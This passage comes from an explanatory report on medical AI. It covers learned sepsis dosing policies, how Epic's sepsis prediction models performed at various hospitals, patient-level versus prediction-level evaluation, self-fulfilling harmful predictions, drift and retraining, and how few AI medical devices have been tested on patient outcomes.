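| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. When it was poor, they often chose a similar plan, such as the same fluid volume with a different vasopressor plan. However, they chose the exact recommended plan more often than unaided doctors did (26.8% against 8.0%), and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, which is a sign of automation bias. None of the three advice formats was significantly better than no advice. The study also relied on specialists' ratings instead of patient outcomes, since nobody treated these patients according to the doctors' answers.

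Tests on live patients have so far been cautious. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the AI Clinician in silent mode at two British hospital trusts before showing its recommendations to staff. In a later pilot, listed in MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, clinicians see the suggested dose and record whether they agree with it, would change their prescription, and would step in if a machine gave the dose automatically. Their answers can help identify unacceptable doses but don't measure whether patients live longer.

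No randomized trial of a learned dosing policy in intensive care appears to have reported results by late 2026. Progress has been faster in diabetes. *Insulin4RL* (2026), a dataset of insulin decisions in intensive care, cites a 2023 proof-of-concept trial of reinforcement learning in type 2 diabetes. Blood sugar is easier to learn from than survival because each reading gives quick feedback on the last dose, while survival is known only at the end.

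Trials are testing when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial that compares starting the drug when other vasopressors reach 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The trial's completion date was July 2026 and its results are due by July 2027, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*. A smaller pilot at the Cleveland Clinic uses the electronic record to assign patients to early or usual timing (FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*). If earlier treatment proves better, that would support the learned rule's general tendency toward earlier use, but not its hour-by-hour choices for individual patients.

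### The case for learned policies

Doctors disagree widely about these treatments. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, doctors working without AI chose an average of 7.7 different plans for the same patient, and fewer than half of their choices were optimal.

Trials can't settle every such disagreement. With 25 doses to choose from every four hours, there are 15,625 ways to treat a patient in the first 12 hours. A trial with 500 patients for each would need nearly eight million people. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the vasopressin study, adds that trials may miss a benefit that depends on choosing the right moment for each patient. Hospital records already contain many of these variations in treatment. Gottesman and colleagues compare ignoring them to telling a clinician not to learn from other clinicians, and they hope AI can help doctors "mimic the best doctors at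 their best moments".

How much patient records can show about a treatment's effect depends on why doctors' choices differ. If two doctors treat similar patients differently out of habit, comparing their patients comes close to an experiment. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* attributes much of the variation in vasopressin use to local habits and resources, which is encouraging for this kind of comparison. If one doctor chose a different treatment because a patient looked gray and clammy, the comparison is misleading. Records usually contain both kinds of variation and rarely distinguish them.

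Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend policies that stay close to what doctors already do. These policies are easier to evaluate because more patients in the data received the treatments they recommend, and a mistake is less likely to be extreme. Such a policy could suggest a small change in practice, which a trial could then test.

### Examining a recommended dose

A clinician should ask how many similar patients received the recommended dose and what happened to them. If none of 20 such patients died, the true risk of death could still be as high as 14%. If the system cannot show how many similar patients there were, the clinician has little reason to depart from usual care. The clinician should also check that the patient is still in the state the system assigned, because a four-hour average can hide a fall in blood pressure that began 20 minutes ago.

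Doctors may have avoided a dose for a reason that is not in the chart. The patient in the Jeter example had a mean blood pressure of about 50 for more than 10 hours, yet staff hardly increased the vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues thought that outside factors probably explained this, such as wrong readings or the patient declining more aggressive treatment. A clinician can look at the patient's skin, listen to the lungs and ask the family, while the program has only the recorded data. HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU* reports that participants in an earlier study of 24 intensive care clinicians worried that the AI lacked this broader picture.

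How much checking a recommendation needs also depends on the harm a wrong dose could do. Vasopressors act almost immediately, so a clinician can often make a small change, watch the blood pressure and reverse the change if needed. Giving two liters of fluid to a patient with heart failure is much harder to reverse. Recommendations to withhold treatment from very sick patients need the most scrutiny, because a model can easily learn to withhold treatment wrongly from old records, and the patient may die as a result.

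## Testing a model on a hospital's own patients

To decide whether to trust a model's output, a clinician needs to know how often such outputs are right in their own hospital. Published accuracy figures usually come from other hospitals, where the patients, laboratories and charting habits differ. External validation means testing a model on patients from a place or time its developers did not use to build it. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients. Researchers have tested Epic's two sepsis models at many hospitals, and the results show how much accuracy can vary between them.

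### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a form of logistic regression that scored every hospital patient every 15 minutes, and each hospital chose the score at which staff would get an alert. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites.

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two-thirds of the total.

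Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures probably comes from timing. The Michigan team excluded scores that appeared after a clinician had intervened, whereas Epic had set the start of sepsis at the moment of intervention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. In a later Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues found a similar drop when they left out scores from after the onset of sepsis.

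Epic disputed the 2021 result. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital must do before using the model and had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed more than the 1,709 cases it did miss, and its AUROC would have been the same.

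Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics on time and whom staff might otherwise have missed. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each of them.

Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 results from three studies and calculated an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% interval, 0.61 to 0.70). The interval shows the uncertainty in that average, so a new hospital's result could fall outside it. Individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Nine of the 11 came from one study and the other two from Michigan, so they cover few health systems.

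The nine-hospital study may help explain the variation. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In Patel and colleagues' figures, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at each of the two where fewer than 5% did. A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower the AUROC, so the likelier cause is that very ill patients without sepsis resemble patients with it.

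Hospital tests sometimes agree with the vendor's. For Epic's deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, Patel and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 at Epic's own test sites.

### The second version at four health systems

The new version, which Epic released in 2022, adds up many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it just after four health systems had retrained it and put it into use. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large academic hospital. Emory, in Atlanta, contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth, in Cleveland, contributed one hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients.

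To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the score at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
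| Sepsis beginning in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

A threshold that works in one place can fail in another. Michigan had to lower its threshold to 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35. Epic's suggested starting point of 25 would also be too high for Michigan. The other three systems would catch more than 60% of their cases at 25, but would also get more false alerts.

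Positive predictive value follows from three of the figures in the table:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At Michigan, correct alerts cover 0.60 × 0.041, or 2.46% of patients, and false alerts cover 0.17 × 0.959, or 16.3%. The positive predictive value is therefore 2.46/18.76, about 13%. At Oregon, correct alerts cover 0.60 × 0.064, or 3.84%, and false alerts cover 0.12 × 0.936, or 11.2%, so the positive predictive value is about 26%.

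Alerts at Oregon were twice as likely to be correct as those at Michigan, partly because sepsis was more common at Oregon and partly because the model gave fewer false alerts there. Michigan's positive predictive value would have been about 18% with Oregon's specificity alone, and about 19% with Oregon's prevalence alone. A nurse at Michigan could not have known from the AUROC of 0.82 that seven of every eight alerts would be false.

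The model did best where most cases began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that starts outside the hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay. Dutta and colleagues' results from Mass General Brigham support this. For predicting sepsis within eight hours of each score, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A critical care unit should therefore not rely on a hospital-wide AUROC, which mostly reflects emergency visits.

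The table also leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if a count is not yet available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. Many of the excluded patients may have looked so ill on arrival that staff did not need an alert, but the study did not check this.

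Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between 7% and 14%. The comparison may slightly favor version 2, because staff saw its alerts while version 1 ran in the background, and an alert can prompt the culture and antibiotic orders that help define sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

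### Scoring by patient or by prediction

A model that produces a new score every 15 minutes may score a patient hundreds of times. The usual test uses only each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, or before discharge if it never does. Suppose a patient develops sepsis 60 hours after admission and has alerts at hours 5, 20, 40 and 57. The model has one success when scored by patient, but three false alerts and one correct one when scored by prediction, with eight hours allowed for sepsis to follow.

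*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of applying both methods to 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals in the Tufts system. The researchers used version 2 of Epic's sepsis model without retraining it locally, and staff did not see the scores.

| Method | AUROC | Positive predictive value | False alerts per correct alert |
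|---|---|---|---|
| By patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| By prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

Using each patient's highest score inflates accuracy because the tester chooses it after learning the patient's outcome. The Tufts team took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, discarding any earlier false alerts, and the highest score of the whole stay for patients without it, though half of those stays lasted less than 4.7 hours.

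A patient with more scores is more likely to have the highest one, even if the scores are meaningless. Eight hours contain 32 scores for the patient with sepsis, and 4.7 hours contain about 19 for the patient without it. If all 51 were random, each would be equally likely to be the highest, so the patient with sepsis would have the highest score 32/51, or 63%, of the time, and a useless model would have an AUROC of 0.63. The real effect is smaller because scores change slowly from one quarter-hour to the next and many patients with sepsis had been in the hospital for less than eight hours.

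The bias can also lower a model's measured performance. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes a test of a model trained on the Boston MIMIC database, using 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Records for patients with sepsis ended at onset, so patients without sepsis usually had longer records and more chances of a high score. Matching record lengths raised the patient-level AUROC by 0.08. The researchers recommend evaluating every hourly prediction instead, a method for which matching made little difference. It gave an AUROC of 0.67 in Berlin, compared with 0.84 in Boston.

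Other prediction-level tests of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model have had better results than the one at Tufts. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Both studies used locally retrained models, which may account for some of the difference.

Differences in method probably account for some of it too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, while the other two teams appear to have pooled scores from all hours. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and early scores were much higher than later ones. A model's pooled AUROC rises when it rates the first few hours as riskier than the third day. That rating is correct, but it does not help a nurse choose between two patients who arrived at the same time.

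A positive predictive value calculated per prediction does not directly measure staff workload. Wong and colleagues found that, for sepsis within four hours, staff would need to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts for each correct one. These figures count every score above the threshold, so a patient who stays above it for two hours adds eight alerts. Over the whole hospital stay, the figure was four to eight.

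Hospitals therefore often mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. When the Tufts team simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that an early false alert in a patient who later develops sepsis suppresses the alerts that would have come just before onset. In the first two hours, 13.6% of scores were above the threshold, compared with fewer than 3% later, so alerts for many patients would be muted during the period when most sepsis begins. The simulation may underestimate the alerts' usefulness, since a first alert could lead a nurse to keep watching the patient, but the study could not test this because nobody saw the alerts.

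### Whether local tuning answers the criticism

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded that most of the studies in the meta-analysis had tested first-generation models and that the current sepsis model has built-in tools for adapting it to each site. Epic also said it already advises customers to validate and customize its models locally.

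The point about old models is fair, since all the sepsis results in the meta-analysis came from version 1. There is less evidence that tuning solves the problem. All four systems in the Wong study had tuned the model, and its positive predictive value still ranged from 13% to 26%. The untuned model at Tufts had a patient-level AUROC of 0.86, within the range for the tuned ones. None of these studies ran tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, which would directly measure what tuning adds.

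Tuning also takes work and a lot of data. Dutta and colleagues had to match each of the model's inputs to their own records, and they had about 250,000 past encounters to train on. A small hospital would take years to collect that many, and its practices might change in the meantime.

Some models transfer well to other hospitals. Duke University built Sepsis Watch, a neural network, from encounters in 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reported a positive predictive value of 16% to 24% at the threshold that caught 60% of cases. Accuracy was similar for Black and White patients.

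The setting probably helped the model. The test covered only patients who came through an emergency department, and only their first 36 hours, when Epic's model also does best. The definition of sepsis relied on vital signs and laboratory results that the tested model also uses, so its inputs could show that a patient was approaching the criteria. All but one of the researchers worked for Duke or for Cohere Med, a private company. Even so, the result shows that a model can keep its accuracy in another state five years later.

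*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that the model was less accurate at a children's hospital system than the vendor's figures indicated, once the researchers accounted for the alert threshold and when alerts reached staff. Sepsis occurred in only 0.34% of the 331,061 visits after the launch. At that rate, even a sepsis model with an excellent sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95% would be correct in only about 5% of its alerts.

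### Running a local test

A hospital can learn how a model will behave by running it in silent mode, where it scores the hospital's own live patients but clinicians don't see its alerts. This is more realistic than scoring old records, which may contain results that were added to the chart hours after the time they describe. It also prevents the alerts from changing the treatment and labels that the hospital will use to judge them. Wong and colleagues could not do this because the four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.

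The test has to run until it includes enough cases. With 100 sepsis cases, an observed sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If 3% of patients have sepsis, the hospital needs to test the model on about 3,300 patients to get 100 cases.

The hospital should choose the definition of sepsis that fits the action the alert will trigger, because at Mass General Brigham, changing only the definition affected how many alerts counted as correct. Someone then has to check the computed labels against patients' charts. The Mass General Brigham team reviewed 35 charts, but even if a review of that size found no errors, up to 8% of the labels could still be wrong.

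The hospital should also count only scores produced before clinicians suspected the disease. In the Wong study, the median warning time before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture was 7.1 hours at Michigan but only 1.4 hours at Emory. Emory's model ranked patients more accurately than Michigan's, but its alerts would have left staff much less time to act.

**Calibration.** Epic's 0-to-100 scores, like COMPOSER's, should not be read as probabilities. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores and measured their calibration error, which divides patients into groups by score:

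error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average predicted risk in group k − observed rate in group k|

Here nₖ is the number of patients in group k and N is the total. The error was 0.05 under the Sepsis-3 definition, so predicted and observed rates differed by an average of 5 percentage points. That is large relative to the 2.9% of patients who had sepsis. A program that gave every patient a risk of 2.9% would have an error near zero on this measure but would be useless. The hospital should compare predicted and observed rates for patients near the alert threshold, where the error affects what staff do.

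A single threshold can work for one group and fail for another even when the model ranks patients well in both. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34, but the threshold of 25 caught only 35% of their 54 sepsis cases. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% of cases but flagged about a third of patients without sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from each group's sepsis rate. Results for small groups are very uncertain, as at Mass General Brigham, which had only 36 sepsis cases among patients in its "multiracial or other" category.

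The hospital should estimate how many alerts a day the threshold would produce and whether staff can answer them. At Summa Health's largest emergency department, a threshold of 0.1 would have produced 147 Sepsis Watch alerts a day and caught nearly every case. Raising it to 0.6 would have cut this to 29 alerts a day and still caught 84% of cases. The earlier version of the Sepsis Watch paper recommends setting the final threshold after a silent trial in which frontline clinicians check whether the flagged patients deserve review.

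Intensive care can produce far more alerts. In the Berlin test, at a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis, the model raised 0.55 alerts per hour for each patient without sepsis. In a unit with 20 such patients, that would be 264 false alerts a day. Muting for four hours after each alert would reduce the number to about 67, but would not make any alert more likely to be correct.

**Net benefit.** The hospital still has to decide whether the correct alerts are worth the false ones. Net benefit, the measure applied earlier to the ovarian tumor model, puts both on one scale:

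net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

A model's net benefit is the number of correct sepsis alerts minus a weighted number of false alerts, divided by the number of patients. The weight depends on the lowest risk of sepsis at which staff would want to act. If that risk is 10%, each false alert counts as one-ninth of a correct one. Never alerting anyone has a net benefit of zero.

Based on the figures in the Wong study, the model would produce about 25 correct and 163 false alerts per 1,000 patients at Michigan, and about 38 correct and 112 false alerts per 1,000 at Oregon. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients as the equivalent number of extra cases found with no false alerts.

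| False alerts staff would accept per case | Michigan | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (p = 10%) | +6.5 | +25.9 |
| 4 (p = 20%) | −16.2 | +10.3 |

If staff would accept only four false alerts per case, the same model at the same sensitivity is worth using at Oregon but worse than using no model at Michigan. Michigan could raise its threshold to reduce false alerts, but the model would then miss more cases. Decision curves, which plot net benefit over a range of values of p, are therefore more useful than a single figure. In the Berlin study, the transferred model showed limited benefit on such a curve.

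Comparing a model with no alerts still overstates its benefit, because doctors find many cases of sepsis without them. The 2021 Michigan test of version 1 allows a stricter comparison. Of the 6,971 hospitalizations the model flagged, only 183 involved patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics on time. If these are the only useful alerts, the other 6,788 take staff time for little benefit, and the net benefit at nine to one is about −15 per 1,000 hospitalizations. The alerts would be worthwhile only if staff accepted at least 37 unproductive assessments for each newly found case. That might be reasonable if a nurse responds to an alert by spending a minute with the patient, but not if the alert leads directly to antibiotics.

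## Whether using a model helps patients

A hospital can confirm that a model is accurate on its own patients and choose a sensible alert threshold without learning whether patients do better when staff use it. Once staff act on the model's scores, they change some patients' care and outcomes, and the hospital then judges the model against those changed outcomes. Measured accuracy can therefore fall because staff prevented the outcomes the model predicted, or rise because the care it prompted caused them.

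### Harmful predictions that confirm themselves

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. In their example, a cancer center wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It uses a model based on tumor growth rate and treats only patients predicted to survive six months. As a result, it withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors, who benefit most.

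An invented example shows what happens to the model's accuracy. Of 1,000 patients, half have slow-growing tumors, and radiotherapy doesn't affect their survival. Of the other half, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Center treats everyone | Center follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 500 with slow-growing tumors | 350 (70%) | 350 (70%) |
| Survivors among 500 with fast-growing tumors | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
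| All survivors | 550 | 450 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The model gives only two scores, so its AUROC is the average of two shares:

AUROC = ½ × [P(slow | survived) + P(fast | died)]

The score's ability to separate survivors from patients who die can be measured by averaging two shares, the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of patients who died who had the lower score. When the center treats everyone, this average is ½ × (350/550 + 300/450), or 0.65. When it follows the model, the average is ½ × (350/450 + 400/550), or 0.75. The average rises because following the model leads to a hundred more deaths, all in the group with the lower score.

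The increase does not depend on the exact figures. If the center withholds an effective treatment from the group with the worse prognosis, that group will have fewer survivors and more deaths, which raises both shares in the formula.

The proof assumes that the treatment, the outcome and the patient feature each have only two values, and that neither outcome is certain in either group. It also assumes that doctors treated everyone or nobody before the model was introduced, that they now treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Intensive care rarely meets the assumption about past treatment, because doctors there already treat some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to later work. In their simulations, harmful models of this kind appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUROC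 sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

Under these assumptions, we can tell whether a change in AUROC indicates harm or benefit only if we know what the model predicts and how doctors treated patients before using it.

| Use of the model | Treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts a bad outcome; doctors treat high-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Predicts a bad outcome; doctors treat high-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
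| Predicts a good outcome; doctors treat patients with a good prognosis | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Predicts a good outcome; doctors treat patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The table leaves out cases in which outcomes stayed the same. A sepsis alert that prompts new treatment is closest to the top row, where an effective treatment lowers the AUROC.

Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumors and only 20% of those patients now survive. For each group of patients,

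change in survival = (share treated after − share treated before) × effect of treatment

For fast-growing tumors, the change is (0 − 1) × 20 points, a fall of 20 points. A model that was calibrated on the old records stays calibrated only if the change is zero in every group, which means that in each group either doctors treated patients as before or the treatment made no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after launch has therefore changed no outcomes, and van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is not useful for treatment decisions.

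That conclusion holds exactly for two groups but only loosely for a real model, where patients with the same score can differ. If using the model helped some of them and harmed others equally, the score would stay calibrated even though outcomes had changed. If the score does lose calibration, someone still has to compare survival with what it was before to tell whether outcomes improved or worsened.

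### A good alert that looks worse

A useful alert can prevent the events it predicts, which makes it look less accurate. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 ward patients as likely to have a cardiac arrest. Without any response, 30 of them would have one, and so would 9 of the other 900. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of those 30 arrests, so only 10 of the flagged patients have one.

| | Nobody responds | Staff respond |
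|---|---|---|
| Arrests among 100 patients with alerts | 30 | 10 |
| Arrests among 900 patients without alerts | 9 | 9 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 53% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.72 |

A hospital that withdrew any model whose AUROC fell by 0.1 would withdraw this one, and the 20 arrests would return.

One way to avoid the problem is to hide the alerts for some patients. *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022) describes a trial in Malmö, Sweden, that randomized 305 intensive care patients. The algorithm scored all of them, but staff saw alerts for only one group. In the other group, researchers could measure the algorithm's accuracy without the alerts influencing treatment. However, those patients go without a possibly useful alert, and accuracy is measured on fewer patients. If 15 patients in the hidden group developed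 sepsis and the algorithm caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points.

Statistical weighting is an alternative when every patient has an alert. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of about 2.1 million encounters at 15 Danish hospitals that compared a machine-learning model with NEWS, a standard bedside score based on vital signs, for predicting death within 24 hours. The researchers weighted patients to allow for treatment that could have prevented a predicted death. The model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did overall, but 78.1 more per 10,000 among patients whom NEWS already rated as high-risk. Results from this kind of weighting depend on how well the records show why patients got treatment.

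### Drift and retraining

Drift is a change in patients, treatments or measurements after a model is trained that makes the model less accurate. Some drift has causes unrelated to the model. For example, when the hospital in Münster changed how it measured blood clotting time in 2019, five curves in its readmission model no longer applied.

A model's alerts can also change the records later used to retrain it. According to The Hospitalist, Epic's deterioration index predicts a combined outcome that includes death, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care and a call to the rapid response team, the critical care staff who come to ward patients who are getting worse. At RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, the software sends the highest-risk alerts directly to that team. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that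 the share of high-risk stays with a call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. The alerts therefore cause part of the outcome that the index predicts. A developer who retrained the index on the new records could conclude that such patients deteriorate more often, when the team was only visiting more of them.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* found that patients received antibiotics in 43.5% of encounters after Epic's sepsis score became visible to staff, compared with the 47.0% expected from earlier records. Recorded sepsis also fell. Common research definitions of sepsis count antibiotic orders, so some of that fall could be due to doctors prescribing less, even if patients were just as ill.

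Retraining on such records can make a harmful policy permanent, as with the hypothetical ECMO rule. In the radiotherapy example, a retrained model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumors, so the center would keep withholding radiotherapy from these patients. The model would be perfectly calibrated on the new data, with an AUROC of 0.75, and would pass every later check because care would no longer change. The new records would include no treated patients with fast-growing tumors, so nobody could learn from them that radiotherapy works.

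Retraining can turn a helpful alert off and on. Suppose a cardiac arrest model sends an alert when the predicted risk is above 20%. Staff respond, and the risk among flagged patients falls from 30% to 10%. The retrained model predicts 10% for the same kind of patient and sends no alert, so the risk goes back up to 30% until the next retraining. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite earlier work by Perdomo, Liley and others on whether accuracy stabilizes over repeated rounds of use and retraining, and what happens to patients meanwhile.

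Studies that follow the whole loop in a hospital, from alert to altered records to retrained model, are hard to find. The changes at RWJBarnabas and in antibiotic use show only that alerts can plausibly alter the data enough to matter. A hospital that intends to retrain its model should at least record which patients had an alert and what staff did about it. Hiding alerts for a small random share of patients would also provide records that the model had not affected.

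### How few devices have outcome evidence

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model helps patients, so their outcomes have to be compared with and without it. Such comparisons are rare. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had results in the trial registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three (0.2%) had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission.

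Of the 34 trials, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer, and 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit as their main measure. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. None of the 22 anesthesiology devices had a registered trial.

The count probably misses some evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues relied on the trial registry, links in FDA documents and searches of published papers, so they would not have found a company's unpublished studies, and they did not look systematically for unregistered ones. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, which may have similar gaps in evidence. The count does not cover the many hospital risk scores used on wards without FDA authorization.

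Some devices don't need a trial that counts deaths. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, and a program can be useful without saving lives if it measures the size of a heart chamber faster than a technician. Requiring such trials is more reasonable for software that affects who gets antibiotics or an intensive care bed, but evidence is limited there too. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts had measured what happened after hospitals used them.

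### Before and after an alert goes live

The simplest outcome study compares patients treated before and after a model's launch. The 2024 study of COMPOSER in San Diego did this, as did a larger 2026 study at RWJBarnabas. Researchers from the hospital group and Rutgers examined 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The share who died fell from 23.1% before the alerts to 18.6% afterward, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for patients' risk. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

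Adjustment reduced the fall in the odds of death from 24% to 18%, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill to begin with. An 18% fall in the odds would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients, which is a large benefit for a software alert.

The increase in team calls seems too small to explain the whole fall in deaths. The share of stays with a call rose by 12.2 percentage points, while the adjusted death rate fell by about 3.3 points. If the extra calls produced the whole benefit, more than one in four of them would have saved a life. Some patients who would have had a call anyway may have had it earlier. The researchers say the benefit probably came from staff education, greater awareness, and two kinds of alert working together, so a hospital that bought only the software should not expect the same result.

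Other changes at the hospitals could also have contributed to the drop in mortality. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot at one hospital in May 2023, tests at three more later that year and repeated adjustments before the full rollout. Any other improvement in care over that period would be counted as an effect of the alerts.

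Measuring patients more often could produce a similar fall in the death rate without saving anyone. Suppose 1,000 patients reach the highest-risk category and 231 die, a rate of 23.1%. After training, nurses check vital signs more often, and the index adds 200 milder cases to the category, of whom 10 die. The death rate falls to 20.1% (241 of 1,200), although the same patients would have died without the training. Risk adjustment would correct for this only to the extent that the added patients' charts record that they were less ill.

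The study of Epic's sepsis score compared 86,884 encounters in the 14 months before the score became visible with 14,254 in the following four months. Mortality in the later period was 1.21%, a third lower than the 1.82% that models trained on the earlier records had predicted. But the health system recorded about 195 encounters a day in the earlier period and 111 a day in the later one. A drop that large suggests the two groups of patients were not alike. If the later data included only patients who had gone home or died by late December, they would also include too few long stays, which tend to involve the sickest people. Until someone explains the drop, the study is weak evidence that the score saves lives.

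### Better comparisons without randomization

Researchers can strengthen a before-and-after study by adding patients who never had the alerts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a Canadian study by Verma and colleagues that did this for CHARTwatch, an alert for patients who are getting worse. The study followed 13,649 admissions to general medicine and 8,470 to specialist units without alerts. This allows a difference-in-differences calculation, which subtracts the change on the wards without alerts from the change on the wards with them. If deaths fell from 10% to 8% on the wards with alerts and from 9% to 8% on the others, the estimated effect would be a reduction of one percentage point, because deaths would probably have fallen by the other point anyway. The method assumes that both kinds of ward would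 have changed by the same amount without the alerts.

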